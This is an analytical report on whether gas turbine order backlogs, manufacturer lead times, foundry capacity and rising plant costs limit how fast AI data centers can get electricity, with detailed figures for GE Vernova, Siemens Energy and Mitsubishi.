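# Gas turbine backlogs and lead times as a limit on power for AI data centers

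## Gas turbines, power plants and what a backlog measures

A gas turbine burns natural gas or another fuel to spin a shaft, which in a power station drives a generator. Three companies make most large gas turbines: GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany) and Mitsubishi Power (Japan). Since 2024 their orders have grown much faster than their output. Over the same period, companies that train and run AI models have begun to seek gigawatts of electricity (one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Many people infer that the supply of turbines now limits how fast AI data centers can grow.

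That inference holds only if three premises are true: the turbine makers' order books are full for years, and AI demand is a large cause; their factories cannot soon make many more turbines; and AI data centers cannot get enough power without them.

In August 2026, Jaffe (2026) put gas turbine order books at 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large machines. More than half of GE Vernova's total is for machines that nobody has firmly ordered yet. The share due to AI is harder to establish than the totals. GE Vernova attributed about 20 percent of its total to data centers and 80 percent to traditional customers in *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026), the transcript of a July call with investors, but a utility may well buy a turbine to serve a data center.

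### How a gas turbine makes electricity

A compressor at the front of a gas turbine draws in air and squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades, which turn the shaft that drives both the compressor and the generator. Hotter gas at the blades generally produces more electricity from the same fuel, but makes the turbine and its maintenance more expensive. The blades and vanes in the hot section, the part just after the burner, must survive the highest temperatures.

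A simple-cycle plant releases the turbine's exhaust, which is still hot enough to boil water. A combined-cycle plant sends the exhaust through a boiler (a "heat recovery steam generator") and uses the steam to drive a second turbine with its own generator. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the efficiency of large combined-cycle plants above 60 percent, 50 to 80 percent higher than that of a gas turbine alone. Those figures imply that a gas turbine alone turns about 33 to 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity.

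A combined-cycle plant produces more power than its gas turbines alone would, but it takes longer to build because it is in effect two power plants, and the steam half requires slow, specialized work. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, list boilermakers to set the pressure parts, pipe welders whose work has to pass radiography, and millwrights who align the turbine to within thousandths. Pandey and colleagues allow about two years for construction and testing after the turbine arrives. The finished plant also starts more slowly, taking 30 minutes or more to reach full output from cold.

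Which design makes sense depends on how many hours a year the plant will run. An efficient turbine saves far more fuel in a plant that runs constantly than in one that covers a few evenings of peak demand. In GE Vernova's *4Q & Full Year 2024 Results* (2025), chief executive Scott Strazik expected many AI data centers to want the H-class, the company's hottest and most efficient heavy-duty design, because they need power around the clock. Strazik saw more simple-cycle demand for the older F-class, which the company finds easier to make.

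### Large machines and small ones

The three big makers sell turbines of very different sizes, and they compete with piston-engine makers at the smaller end. The ranges below combine figures from Pandey and colleagues and from Holbrook and colleagues.

| Machine | Power per unit | Cold start to full output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty gas turbine | Up to several hundred MW; current large models about 400 MW | 30 minutes or more in a combined-cycle plant | Utility power plants that run most of the time |
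| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | Usually about 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | Peak demand on the grid; fast power for data centers |
| Industrial gas turbine (a small machine designed for use on the ground) | About 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | Steady power for industrial sites and, increasingly, data centers |
| Reciprocating engine (a piston engine burning gas) | About 0.5–20 MW | About 10 minutes | Peak demand, backup, data centers |

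According to Pandey and colleagues, only utilities and independent power producers had reason to buy a turbine above 250 megawatts until the AI boom. The core of a heavy-duty turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels by special barge, rail car or trailer. Some aeroderivative turbines fit on two tractor trailers, and crews usually install them in two to four weeks.

Turbine makers report orders in gigawatts, so one 400-megawatt turbine adds about as much to the total as a dozen of GE Vernova's 34-megawatt aeroderivatives, even though the two types require different production steps and often go to different kinds of buyers.

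### Why a data center would make its own electricity

Most American data centers still run on grid power, but they have to wait for more of it. Pandey and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that developers in Texas were filing tens of gigawatts of requests for data center connections every month, while approvals over the previous twelve months totaled barely more than one gigawatt. New power plants also wait in a queue, and most types take up to five years to go from application to operation.

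Part of the queue is speculative. Developers file with several utilities at once because they don't know which will answer first, and each extra request slows the engineering studies for everyone. The utility AEP Ohio had 35 gigawatts of requests in mid-2024, and the applicants behind 68 percent of that capacity did not control the land they proposed to build on.

Utilities can also miss the dates they promise. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 megawatts in 2027, then postpones to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility often pays little or no penalty, and the data center's owner bears the loss.

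That loss can be large. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a company renting out AI computing power earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so opening a 200-megawatt site six months early would bring in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues used a far higher figure of up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, and put the cost of a power plant to support a gigawatt of computing at roughly $5 billion. At that rate, the computing would earn the cost of the plant in about 20 days.

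The lower estimate is revenue from renting out computing power. The higher one is what a leading AI developer might collect by selling its models' output if every megawatt served paying customers. Neither subtracts the cost of the chips. SemiAnalysis, which published both, also sells market data to the companies involved. Even by the lower estimate, a six-month delay to a gigawatt of computing costs $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue, about the price of the whole power plant, so a buyer will accept an inefficient generator if it comes sooner.

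Hence the interest in behind-the-meter power. The meter sits where a site's wires meet the utility's, and anything on the site's side of that point is behind it, whether or not the site has a grid connection. In practice there are a few main arrangements, and a site may move from one to another:

- **Temporary, or "bridge," power.** The data center opens on its own generators and switches to the grid when the utility is ready. The generators then serve as backup, or the owner moves them elsewhere. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, using rented turbines and truck-mounted engines.
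- **Permanent off-grid power.** The site never connects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give Meta's Ohio campus as an example.
- **Grid as backup.** The on-site plant carries the load and the grid covers its failures. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect 99 or 99.9 percent availability on their own and one more "nine" with a grid connection. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts expected downtime from about 88 hours a year to about 9.

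A data center that runs off-grid needs spare turbines. For a 200-megawatt site, Pandey and colleagues outline a fleet of nine 30-megawatt aeroderivative turbines. Seven run, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth is free for maintenance. A single spare 400-megawatt turbine is a far bigger purchase, so the most efficient turbine is not necessarily the cheapest way to power an isolated site.

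Turbine makers sell into more than one of these arrangements. GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) presents aeroderivatives and other smaller units as bridge power now, and heavy-duty turbines as supply for the end of the decade. A data center can also depend on a heavy-duty turbine without owning one. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, for example, will draw grid power from new combined-cycle plants that the utility Entergy is building.

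### From reservation to first electricity

Four terms describe a buyer's place in the queue, and news reports often confuse them. *Firm backlog* is the turbines under binding contract that the maker has not yet delivered. A *slot reservation* is a paid agreement that holds a future place in the factory schedule before the buyer signs a firm order. *Lead time* is the time from order to delivery. *Time to power* is the time from the decision to build until the data center receives electricity.

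For the first quarter of 2025, GE Vernova (2025) reported 29 gigawatts of gas equipment in backlog and, separately, 21 gigawatts of reservations "not yet in backlog". The company expected reservations from 2024 to become orders within one to two years. For example, a project for Oglethorpe Power, a cooperative in Georgia, began with a reservation in late 2024, and GE Vernova expected to book the order in 2025. Buyers can also reserve smaller turbines. Maritime Electric (2025), a Canadian utility, submitted a draft agreement to reserve two from the supplier ProEnergy.

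Reserving a turbine costs little compared with building a power plant, so a developer unsure of its site or customer can hold a delivery date at relatively low cost. According to GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025), all three large makers charge reservation fees, and two affiliated Kentucky utilities had to pay GE Vernova $25 million to hold a turbine for a plant due in 2030. The plant in GridLab's data that fits this description, Brown 12, has an estimated cost of $1.38 billion, so the fee is just under 2 percent of that.

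Suppose a developer decides in January 2027 to build a combined-cycle plant around one 400-megawatt turbine, and pays for a reservation that month. The manufacturer adds 0.4 gigawatts to its reservations but not to its firm backlog. In January 2028 the developer signs the order, and the 0.4 gigawatts move from reservations to backlog. The total under contract stays the same, so anyone who adds the 2027 reservations to the 2028 orders counts this turbine twice. In January 2031 the turbine ships and is removed from the backlog. The lead time is three years measured from the order, or four measured from the reservation.

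If construction and testing take two years after delivery, the data center gets power in January 2033. The time to power is then six years, twice the lead time.

Projects can save some of this time by preparing the site while the manufacturer builds the turbine. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put turbine lead times at three to four years, up from about 18 months historically, and the full development of a combined-cycle plant at four to six years. A three-year lead time followed by two years of construction would take five years, so a four-year project must overlap the two. Faster turbine manufacturing would shorten only part of the wait, because the plant would still have to be built.

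At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had 51 of its HA turbines, its largest, on order, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to US regulators. Crews were installing and testing another 43, which gives an idea of how many turbines had been delivered but were not yet in service.

A delivered turbine also does not guarantee a plant. Holbrook and colleagues divide a behind-the-meter project into six hurdles: contracts and financing, permits, fuel, equipment, workforce, and the physics of running without a grid. The turbine is part of only the equipment hurdle. The developer Advanced Power could offer power "as early as 2029" from Maple Creek, a 640-megawatt plant, because it had permits, land and a place in the grid queue as well as an H-class turbine.

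### Why backlog divided by output is only a rough guide

Dividing a manufacturer's backlog by its yearly production gives a quick estimate of the wait for a new turbine, but the result depends on whether reservations are counted. GE Vernova's figures from July 2026 put its production at 20 gigawatts a year. At that rate, filling its firm backlog of 53 gigawatts would take about two years and eight months, until early 2029. Adding the 63 gigawatts of reservations extends the wait to nearly six years, until spring 2032. The company said its agreements ran into 2031.

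An estimate based only on firm backlog leaves out customers who already hold places in the schedule. Applying today's production rate to the full total ignores GE Vernova's plan to raise output to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those points, the company would work through the 116 gigawatts in early 2031, which matches its own account. That date assumes the company meets its targets, and missing one would delay every later delivery.

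A single average also combines different products. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivatives. A buyer's wait depends on the schedule for the particular model they want, so the company-wide ratio may be a poor guide to how long they will wait.

Holbrook and colleagues report that some companies have paid deposits on turbines, mainly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without a data center to put them in. These buyers resemble the applicants in the grid queue who have no site. Some of their delivery slots are resold. One sold for 16 percent above its fixed price, or 46 percent with all costs included, and a resold slot can bring a turbine within about two years instead of five. The published backlog may therefore overstate the wait for a developer losing billions of dollars to delay, if someone ahead in the queue is willing to sell.

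## Orders and delivery dates at GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

The turbine makers have several years of work under contract, and GE Vernova's total has more than doubled since early 2025. It is harder to tell how much of that work comes from AI and how much will result in finished power plants.

### GE Vernova's order book

The table gives GE Vernova's gas turbines under contract at the end of each quarter, in gigawatts. The split is blank where the company's headline results give only a total.

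| Date | Firm backlog | Slot reservations | Total | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 29 | 21 | 50 | |
| June 2025 | | | 55 | +5 |
| September 2025 | | | 62 | +7 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 | +21 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 | +17 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 | +16 |
| September 2026 | | | 122 | +6 |
| December 2026 (company target) | | | at least 130 | at least +8 |

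Published figures for GE Vernova's reservations at the end of 2024 conflict, probably because some count only those signed that year and others count all that the company held. GE Vernova reported that in 2024 it signed 9 gigawatts of reservations and booked about 20 gigawatts of firm orders, double the 2023 level. By March 2025 it held 21 gigawatts of reservations. It had signed only 8 gigawatts of new reservations and firm orders combined that quarter, so it must have entered 2025 with at least 13 gigawatts reserved.

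GE Vernova's new gas turbine contracts, including both orders and reservations, rose from 8 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2025 to 9 in the second and 12 in the third, then doubled to 24 in the fourth. Its total under contract grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in that last quarter (GE Vernova, 2026). The company signed another 21 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026) and 20 in the second.

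Then signings slowed. In October 2026, GE Vernova (2026) reported a total of 122 gigawatts, up only 6 from June. Faster production explains a little of the slower growth, since the company shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter and planned to ship about 5 in the third. If it shipped that much, it signed about 11 gigawatts of new contracts in the third quarter, roughly half as much as in each of the two previous quarters and close to the 12 it signed in the same quarter of 2025.

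In July, the company had forecast at least 125 gigawatts by December, which implied growth of only 9 gigawatts over six months. In October, it raised the forecast to 130 gigawatts. Reaching that would take about 13 gigawatts of new contracts in the fourth quarter if shipments stay near 5 gigawatts.

GE Vernova's orders did not slow in dollar terms. Company-wide orders reached $29 billion in the third quarter, up 96 percent from a year earlier after adjusting for acquisitions, led by power equipment. That figure excludes new reservations, so orders can be high in a quarter with few new customers. In July, chief executive Scott Strazik expected enough reservations to become orders in the second half of the year for firm backlog to overtake reservations.

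### Three totals that do not count the same things

GE Vernova's figure covers gas turbines of every size, including aeroderivatives, though the large HA model makes up more than half of it. The figure excludes steam turbines. At an investor conference in March 2026, Strazik gave the example of new plants in Vietnam that will each produce 1.6 gigawatts but add only about one gigawatt to the company's count (transcript in GE Vernova, 2026). The 116 gigawatts under contract in June will therefore support power plants with a total output well above 116 gigawatts.

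Siemens Energy booked 15 gigawatts of turbine orders in a single quarter, which brought its backlog to 69 gigawatts, according to Jaffe. If that backlog consists only of firm orders, it was larger than GE Vernova's firm backlog of 53 gigawatts in mid-2026. If it includes reservations, the comparable figure for GE Vernova is 116 gigawatts.

Mitsubishi's 35 gigawatts cover only its large turbines, so its smaller ones would add to that figure. The three published totals add up to 220 gigawatts, but this sum mixes firm orders with reservations and includes small turbines for one maker while excluding them for another. It gives a fair idea of scale but is unreliable for calculating market shares.

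### When a new turbine would arrive

Delivery dates for new orders are quickly getting later. In March 2026 GE Vernova could not deliver a new heavy-duty turbine before 2029, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not expect a turbine shipped in 2029 to enter service until 2031. By July the company expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030, with buyers for more than half of its 2031 production, and had begun discussing 2032.

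A customer who signs in December 2026 for a 2031 slot will wait between four and five years for delivery, which once normally took about 18 months. Strazik allows up to another 18 months to install and test a heavy-duty turbine after it ships, so first power would come in 2032 or 2033. SemiAnalysis's June estimate of three to four years was probably fair at the time, but it is now low for a buyer joining the back of GE Vernova's queue.

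These dates can be later than the earliest the factory could have delivered. In the May transcript of GE Vernova's *Bernstein 42nd Annual Strategic Decisions Conference* (2026), Strazik said that after the first quarter the company still had some slots to sell for 2029 but had already sold many for 2030, because buyers could not find a construction firm that would commit to having a site ready in time for the earlier turbines.

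Strazik has a reason to stress this, because it also justifies GE Vernova's caution about adding factory capacity. But the unsold slots show that a 2030 delivery date doesn't prove a turbine shortage, since at least some customers with that date could have had a turbine a year sooner but had nowhere to put it.

### How much of the demand comes from AI

GE Vernova described the data center share of its gas business three times in 2026, in slightly different terms.

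In March, Strazik said data centers made up 10 to 15 percent of firm backlog and about a third of reservations. Based on year-end totals, that is 4 to 6 gigawatts of firm orders and about 14 gigawatts of reservations. Together they come to 18 to 20 gigawatts, or 22 to 24 percent of the 83 gigawatts under contract. In May he said data centers made up 20 to 25 percent of the backlog, which is closer to their share of the combined total than to their share of firm orders.

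GE Vernova's July figure of 20 percent could mean a fifth of the gigawatts or a fifth of the customers, because the company gave it in a sentence about its roughly 100 customers in 26 countries. The earlier figures suggest it means gigawatts, since they give nearly the same share. If so, data centers had contracted for about 23 of the 116 gigawatts.

Data centers' share of GE Vernova's total orders and reservations barely changed in the first half of 2026, and may have fallen. The total grew by 33 gigawatts, but the part the company attributed to data centers grew by only 3 to 5 gigawatts. Because the company rounds its figures, the data center growth could be a few gigawatts higher, but direct purchases for data centers cannot explain most of the increase. Strazik expected data centers to make up about a third of firm orders in 2026 and to stay near that level for years. This can happen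 without their share of the total rising, because reservations they signed earlier are now becoming orders.

Without direct data center contracts, the June total would be about 93 gigawatts, which is more than four and a half years of work at GE Vernova's current output of 20 gigawatts a year. Those contracts add a little over one year to the queue.

Much of the rest comes from outside the United States. American buyers held more than half of GE Vernova's gas commitments in March, and the other large customers had varied reasons to buy:

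- **Vietnam** signed contracts for four plants of 1.6 gigawatts each in the first five months of 2026. They will burn imported liquefied natural gas, in a country whose entire power system has about 90 gigawatts of capacity.
- **Saudi Arabia** still gets 45 percent of its electricity from heavy fuel oil and is replacing it with gas and solar.
- **Taiwan** has more than 10 gigawatts of GE Vernova's most efficient turbines running or on the way. Strazik linked its need for further plants to the expansion of the chipmaker TSMC, so part of this demand does come from AI, though from making the chips rather than running them.

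The direct figure still understates AI's role, because Strazik was counting only sales "direct to the data centers." A turbine that Entergy buys for the plants that will serve Meta's Louisiana campus counts as a sale to a traditional customer. The order book doesn't show how large this indirect demand is, but its limits are fairly clear. If half of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts is for the United States, including all 23 gigawatts of direct data center contracts, then American utilities and other traditional buyers hold about 35 gigawatts. If half of that served data centers through the grid, AI would account for about 40 gigawatts, or 35 percent of the 116-gigawatt total. Even if all of it did, which is implausible, the share would be about half.

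AI is a large cause of GE Vernova's backlog, probably the largest, but the company would have a long queue without it. The breakdown of GE Vernova's orders can't be assumed to apply to Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi, which may sell to a different mix of countries and customers.

### How binding the commitments are

Much of GE Vernova's total consists of reservations, so the size of the queue depends partly on how many of the customers holding them go on to buy.

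GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in March that customers had often paid 20 to 25 percent of the turbine contract price as a deposit. Two Kentucky utilities paid a $25 million fee, or about 5 percent of GE Vernova's estimated $460 million share of their project. That estimate assumes the company supplies about a third of the project's value, as it does for a typical combined-cycle plant. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took in $6.4 billion from changes in working capital, mainly down payments on turbines and grid equipment.

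How strongly a deposit commits a buyer depends on how much of it the seller can keep under the contract. Strazik did not say how much a customer would lose by canceling, or whether that amount grows as delivery approaches. A buyer who could recover most of the deposit can reserve a turbine at little cost, while one who would forfeit all of it has a strong reason to build or to find someone else who will.

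Many of these customers are far from starting construction. GE Vernova accepts reservations from buyers who have not yet arranged fuel or hired a construction firm, and some data center companies have paid deposits before choosing a site for the turbine. The company moves a turbine from reservation to firm backlog only when the project has a credible schedule, including a gas pipeline and a builder. In March that move was taking 6 to 18 months, and Strazik expected it to take longer as customers reserved slots further ahead.

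A missing site is a worse sign for some buyers than others. Strazik said in May that large customers show GE Vernova many more projects than they buy turbines for, because they expect some projects to fail. Local opposition has already stopped or delayed several data centers. A company with twenty possible sites and turbines for ten can lose a few sites and still use every machine. The speculative buyers that Holbrook and colleagues describe have paid deposits but have no data center to supply and no spare sites. If financing or a tenant falls through, they have to sell the slot or give it up.

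If many holders were trying to get rid of their delivery slots, the slots should resell at a discount, but the one published resale fetched a premium of at least 16 percent. A single sale is thin evidence, and this one was for an early delivery date, for which a data center developer will pay a great deal, so the premium is a poor guide to the value of a slot in 2031.

Even if half of the reservations outstanding in June 2026 had lapsed, GE Vernova would still have had about 85 gigawatts under contract, more than four years of work at its current rate. The lapses would probably be little help to a developer who needs power in 2028, because buyers have been reserving later slots and most of the freed turbines would be due around 2030 and 2031.

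### Whether orders have peaked

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis warned of a temporary peak in turbine orders. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Strazik whether 2026 could be the peak year. Strazik answered that the total under contract would keep growing through 2027, even though the factories would ship at least 30 gigawatts over the next six quarters.

The backlog grows whenever new contracts exceed shipments, so at 20 gigawatts of output a year, GE Vernova could sign 30 gigawatts in 2027 and still report a larger backlog. It signed 53 gigawatts in 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Annual orders could therefore fall by half from their 2026 level without contradicting anything Strazik promised. He said future orders would depend on how many years ahead customers are willing to commit and how quickly they can secure construction firms.

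The third-quarter figures fit the warning, but a shortage of attractive delivery dates at GE Vernova would also explain them. With most production through 2030 already committed, a new customer in the autumn of 2026 was mostly choosing among turbines for 2031 and later. Some customers will wait until they know more about their sites, and others will buy smaller machines that arrive sooner. GE Vernova's new contracts would then fall even if demand for turbines stayed the same.

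The next few quarters should help show which explanation is right. If customers are losing interest, reservations should lapse, resold slots should become cheaper, and earlier delivery dates should become available again. If they are only reluctant to commit so far ahead, reservations should keep turning into firm orders while new signings stay low. Dollar orders nearly doubled in the third quarter, which points toward the second explanation, but those orders largely reflect decisions customers made months earlier, when they paid their deposits.

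## How fast turbine output can grow, and what new gas plants cost

Turbine makers are expanding, but few of the extra machines will arrive before 2029. Company plans imply that the main suppliers outside China and Russia could raise their combined output from roughly 55 gigawatts a year in 2026 to about 90 around 2030. Factories therefore cannot make many more turbines in time for a developer who needs power in 2027 or 2028, but this limit eases toward the end of the decade.

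### Output in 2026 and plans for 2030

GE Vernova has published the most detailed plan for raising output, and has increased its target twice in under a year. Utility Dive reported in autumn 2025 that chief executive Scott Strazik did not yet see a reason to go beyond 20 gigawatts a year. That December, GE Vernova (2025) announced another 4 gigawatts a year from its two existing plants. Half would come from Belfort, France, which has spare capacity for an older 90-megawatt turbine, and half from Greenville, South Carolina, where a new labor contract allows normal shifts on weekends. The company now expects to reach 24 gigawatts a year in 2028, and in July 2026 it added a target of 30 gigawatts a year for 2030.

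GE Vernova only reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, when it shipped 5 gigawatts, up from 3 in the second (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). Another 5 in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 17, close to the "high teens" that GE Vernova (2026) forecast in January. The first full year at 20 gigawatts will be 2027.

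Siemens Energy plans to raise its gas turbine output from about 20 gigawatts a year to more than 30 between 2028 and 2030. Its output may already be somewhat above 20, since it shipped 6 gigawatts between April and June 2026 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), but one strong quarter doesn't establish a yearly rate. Mitsubishi first planned to increase its capacity by 30 percent and now intends to double it (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*).

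Mitsubishi's plan is hard to convert into gigawatts without knowing its present output. If its 35-gigawatt backlog is about three years of work, as Siemens Energy's is, the company makes about 12 gigawatts of large turbines a year.

Two smaller makers are also selling to American buyers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to a headline in ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026). Both start from a small base. Even a dozen of Doosan's 380-megawatt turbines a year would total only 4.6 gigawatts.

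| Maker | Output in 2026 (GW a year) | Output around 2030 (GW a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 | 30 | Company figures; 2026 is the rate since July |
| Siemens Energy | About 20 | More than 30 | Company plan |
| Mitsubishi | About 12 | About 24 | Estimate from backlog, then doubled |
| Doosan and Ansaldo | About 3 | About 6 | Rough estimate |
| **Total** | **About 55** | **About 90** | |

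The total could easily be off by 5 or 10 gigawatts, mostly because Mitsubishi's current output is a guess. That guess affects the growth rate less. Whether Mitsubishi makes 8 or 16 gigawatts a year today, the total grows by 60 to 70 percent, or about 13 percent a year. The table also assumes that every company meets its target.

### How long GE Vernova's orders would last

GE Vernova's order book shows that the expansion does little for buyers who need a turbine soon. The table compares how quickly the company would deliver the 116 gigawatts it had under contract in mid-2026 if output stayed at 20 gigawatts a year and if it grew as planned. The plan gives no figures for 2027 and 2029, so the table uses the midpoint between the years on either side.

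| Period | Planned output (GW) | Left at end of period, on the plan (GW) | Left at a constant 20 GW a year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 | 106 | 106 |
| 2027 | 22 | 84 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 60 | 66 |
| 2029 | 27 | 33 | 46 |
| 2030 | 30 | 3 | 26 |
| 2031 | at least 30 | 0 (by February) | 6 |

The expansion moves the end of the queue from spring 2032 to early 2031, but most of the extra output comes after 2028. GE Vernova would have delivered 6 gigawatts more than at a constant rate by the end of 2028, and 23 gigawatts more by the end of 2030. The 2028 figure may be too high, because Strazik spoke in July of staying at 20 gigawatts through 2027, which would cut it to 4.

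If output reached 24 gigawatts in 2028 and then stopped growing, the company would finish the same orders in mid-2031, about five months later than on the full plan. The final increase to 30 gigawatts therefore matters mostly to customers who have not signed yet. Ehsan reported that GE Vernova already sold several 2032 slots in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers remember two painful slumps. The first followed a boom in the late 1990s, when American states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition and independent developers ordered gas plants, hoping to sell power at high prices. So many plants opened that prices fell. After the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, lenders became wary of the whole sector, and developers canceled orders or put turbines into storage. Two of the larger power producers, Mirant and NRG, filed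 for bankruptcy in 2003.

The second slump came in the late 2010s, when wind and solar power were becoming cheap and electricity demand in rich countries was barely growing. In November 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand would settle at around 110. It announced about 6,900 job cuts, and GE announced 12,000 in its power business a few weeks later. In 2018 GE wrote off $22 billion, largely because it had bought the power business of the French company Alstom. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), the industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity.

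GE Vernova designed its current expansion to reduce the damage from another slump. It is installing about 400 new machine tools in existing buildings by the end of 2026, with more planned to meet the 2030 target, and is covering the cost with customers' down payments. It also expects to use some of the capacity for maintenance, so factories that make parts for new turbines in 2030 could make replacement parts in 2035. About 130 of its large HA turbines are running now, and delivering its current orders will bring the total to 325. A turbine that runs constantly needs a major overhaul about every four years, so the larger fleet would need around 80 overhauls a year, up from just over 30 today.

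That lowers the risk of expanding, but manufacturers also profit from a shortage. When a manufacturer has already sold its next four years of output, a larger factory mostly lets it deliver existing orders sooner, and weakens its position in price negotiations with new customers.

Both leading companies expect much higher profit margins. GE Vernova forecast that its operating margin, measured before interest, tax and depreciation, would rise from 8.5 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2028. It attributed its confidence to orders already on the books. Siemens Energy aims for 20 to 22 percent in its 2030 financial year, up from 12.4 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Morningstar's *Siemens Energy Targets Steeper Profit Gains Through 2030* (2026). These margins cover each company's whole business, including grid equipment, so turbine prices explain only part of the expected increase.

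GE Vernova and Siemens Energy seem to have enough money to expand their factories faster, if they wanted to and could get the parts. By July 2026, GE Vernova had returned about $4 billion to shareholders that year and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined. Siemens Energy will buy back up to 9 billion euros of additional shares by 2030.

How much manufacturers want to expand is open to dispute. On GE Vernova's July call, an analyst recalled the company saying that it might expand if it had more than five years of output under contract. The 116 gigawatts under contract were 5.8 times current yearly output but only 3.9 times the 2030 target of 30 gigawatts a year. By that rule, the company would have little reason to plan beyond the target until its contracts passed 150 gigawatts. Strazik considered supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines "very balanced" over the next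 six years. His customers will wait until 2031, but a developer who wants a turbine in 2028 would probably disagree with him.

### Why blades are slow to make

The gas that reaches the first blades of a modern heavy-duty turbine is hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside them, and a ceramic coating insulates the outside. They are also under enormous force because the shaft turns 3,000 or 3,600 times a minute. Hot metal under that load slowly stretches and tends to crack along the boundaries between its crystals. Manufacturers therefore make the blades that face the harshest conditions as single crystals of nickel alloy, which have no such boundaries.

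To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry molds a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages and injects wax around it in the shape of the blade. Workers dip the wax repeatedly in liquid ceramic, which hardens into a shell, and then melt the wax out. They pour molten alloy into the empty space under vacuum and draw the mold slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end to the other. A narrow spiral passage at the cold end lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows to fill the mold. A caustic solution then dissolves the core, leaving the cooling passages.

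During casting, the core can crack or shift, which leaves a wall too thin, or a second crystal can start to grow. Inspectors X-ray the inside of the blade and test the crystal's alignment separately, and many faults mean scrapping the blade. These problems are worse for heavy-duty power plant blades than for jet engine blades because the power plant blades are much larger. They cool more slowly, which occupies the furnace for longer and gives defects more time to form.

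A new furnace adds little output at first. The foundry has to find temperatures and speeds that consistently produce good blades, and the turbine maker cuts up and tests samples before it accepts the part. This can take a year or more for a new design or site, so a turbine maker can't simply move an order to another foundry if its supplier falls behind.

Four companies dominate this work in the West: Precision Castparts, Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply aircraft engine makers, which need blades for new planes and for engines already flying. Aeroderivative turbines face the same competition for blades because their hot sections come from aircraft designs. GE Vernova's LM6000, for example, derives from an engine that powers Boeing 747s and 767s.

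GE Vernova's timetable suggests that the timing of its next increase in output depends more on parts than on machine tools. The company expects to have about 400 new machines in place by the end of 2026 but does not plan to reach 24 gigawatts until 2028. Strazik said in July that the castings and forgings for that increase would arrive in 2027. Half of the increase comes from Belfort, where the company needs no new capital investment. Factory labor is probably less of an obstacle, since GE Vernova began hiring and training workers for the 20-gigawatt rate about a year before it needed them.

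The supplier Howmet raised its capital spending in 2025 to make more blades for aircraft and power turbines. GE Vernova has secured "significant supply chain capacity" for its 2030 target. It also bought a parts business from the supplier Woodward to gain more control over its supply chain, and its CEO, Scott Strazik, wants to make similar purchases. These commitments make the 2028 target fairly credible. The 2030 target depends on foundries, which have more time to prepare for it but must also build more.

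Elon Musk plans for SpaceX to make its own gas turbines to get around the delivery bottleneck, according to *SpaceX-Energiehunger bewegt Tesla und Siemens Energy* (Voss, 2026). SpaceX already makes turbines for the fuel pumps of its rocket engines, so it has relevant experience with hot metal parts. But those turbines run for minutes at a time, while a power plant needs blades that last for tens of thousands of hours. SpaceX would have to develop or buy such blades and prove them in long tests, so it is unlikely to add much to turbine supply before 2029.

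### What a new gas plant costs

The cost of a new American combined-cycle plant has more than doubled since 2023. That year, the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy estimated for the US Energy Information Administration that a plant with one large gas turbine would cost $921 per kilowatt. In 2024 Entergy asked Louisiana's regulator to approve three plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, totaling 2,262 megawatts, for $3.2 billion, or about $1,415 per kilowatt. The estimate for Brown 12, a 645-megawatt plant in Kentucky, is $1.38 billion, or about $2,140 per kilowatt.

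| Date of estimate | Plant | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Typical plant with one gas turbine | $921 |
| 2024 | Three Entergy plants in Louisiana | About $1,410 |
| 2025 | Brown 12, Kentucky | About $2,140 |
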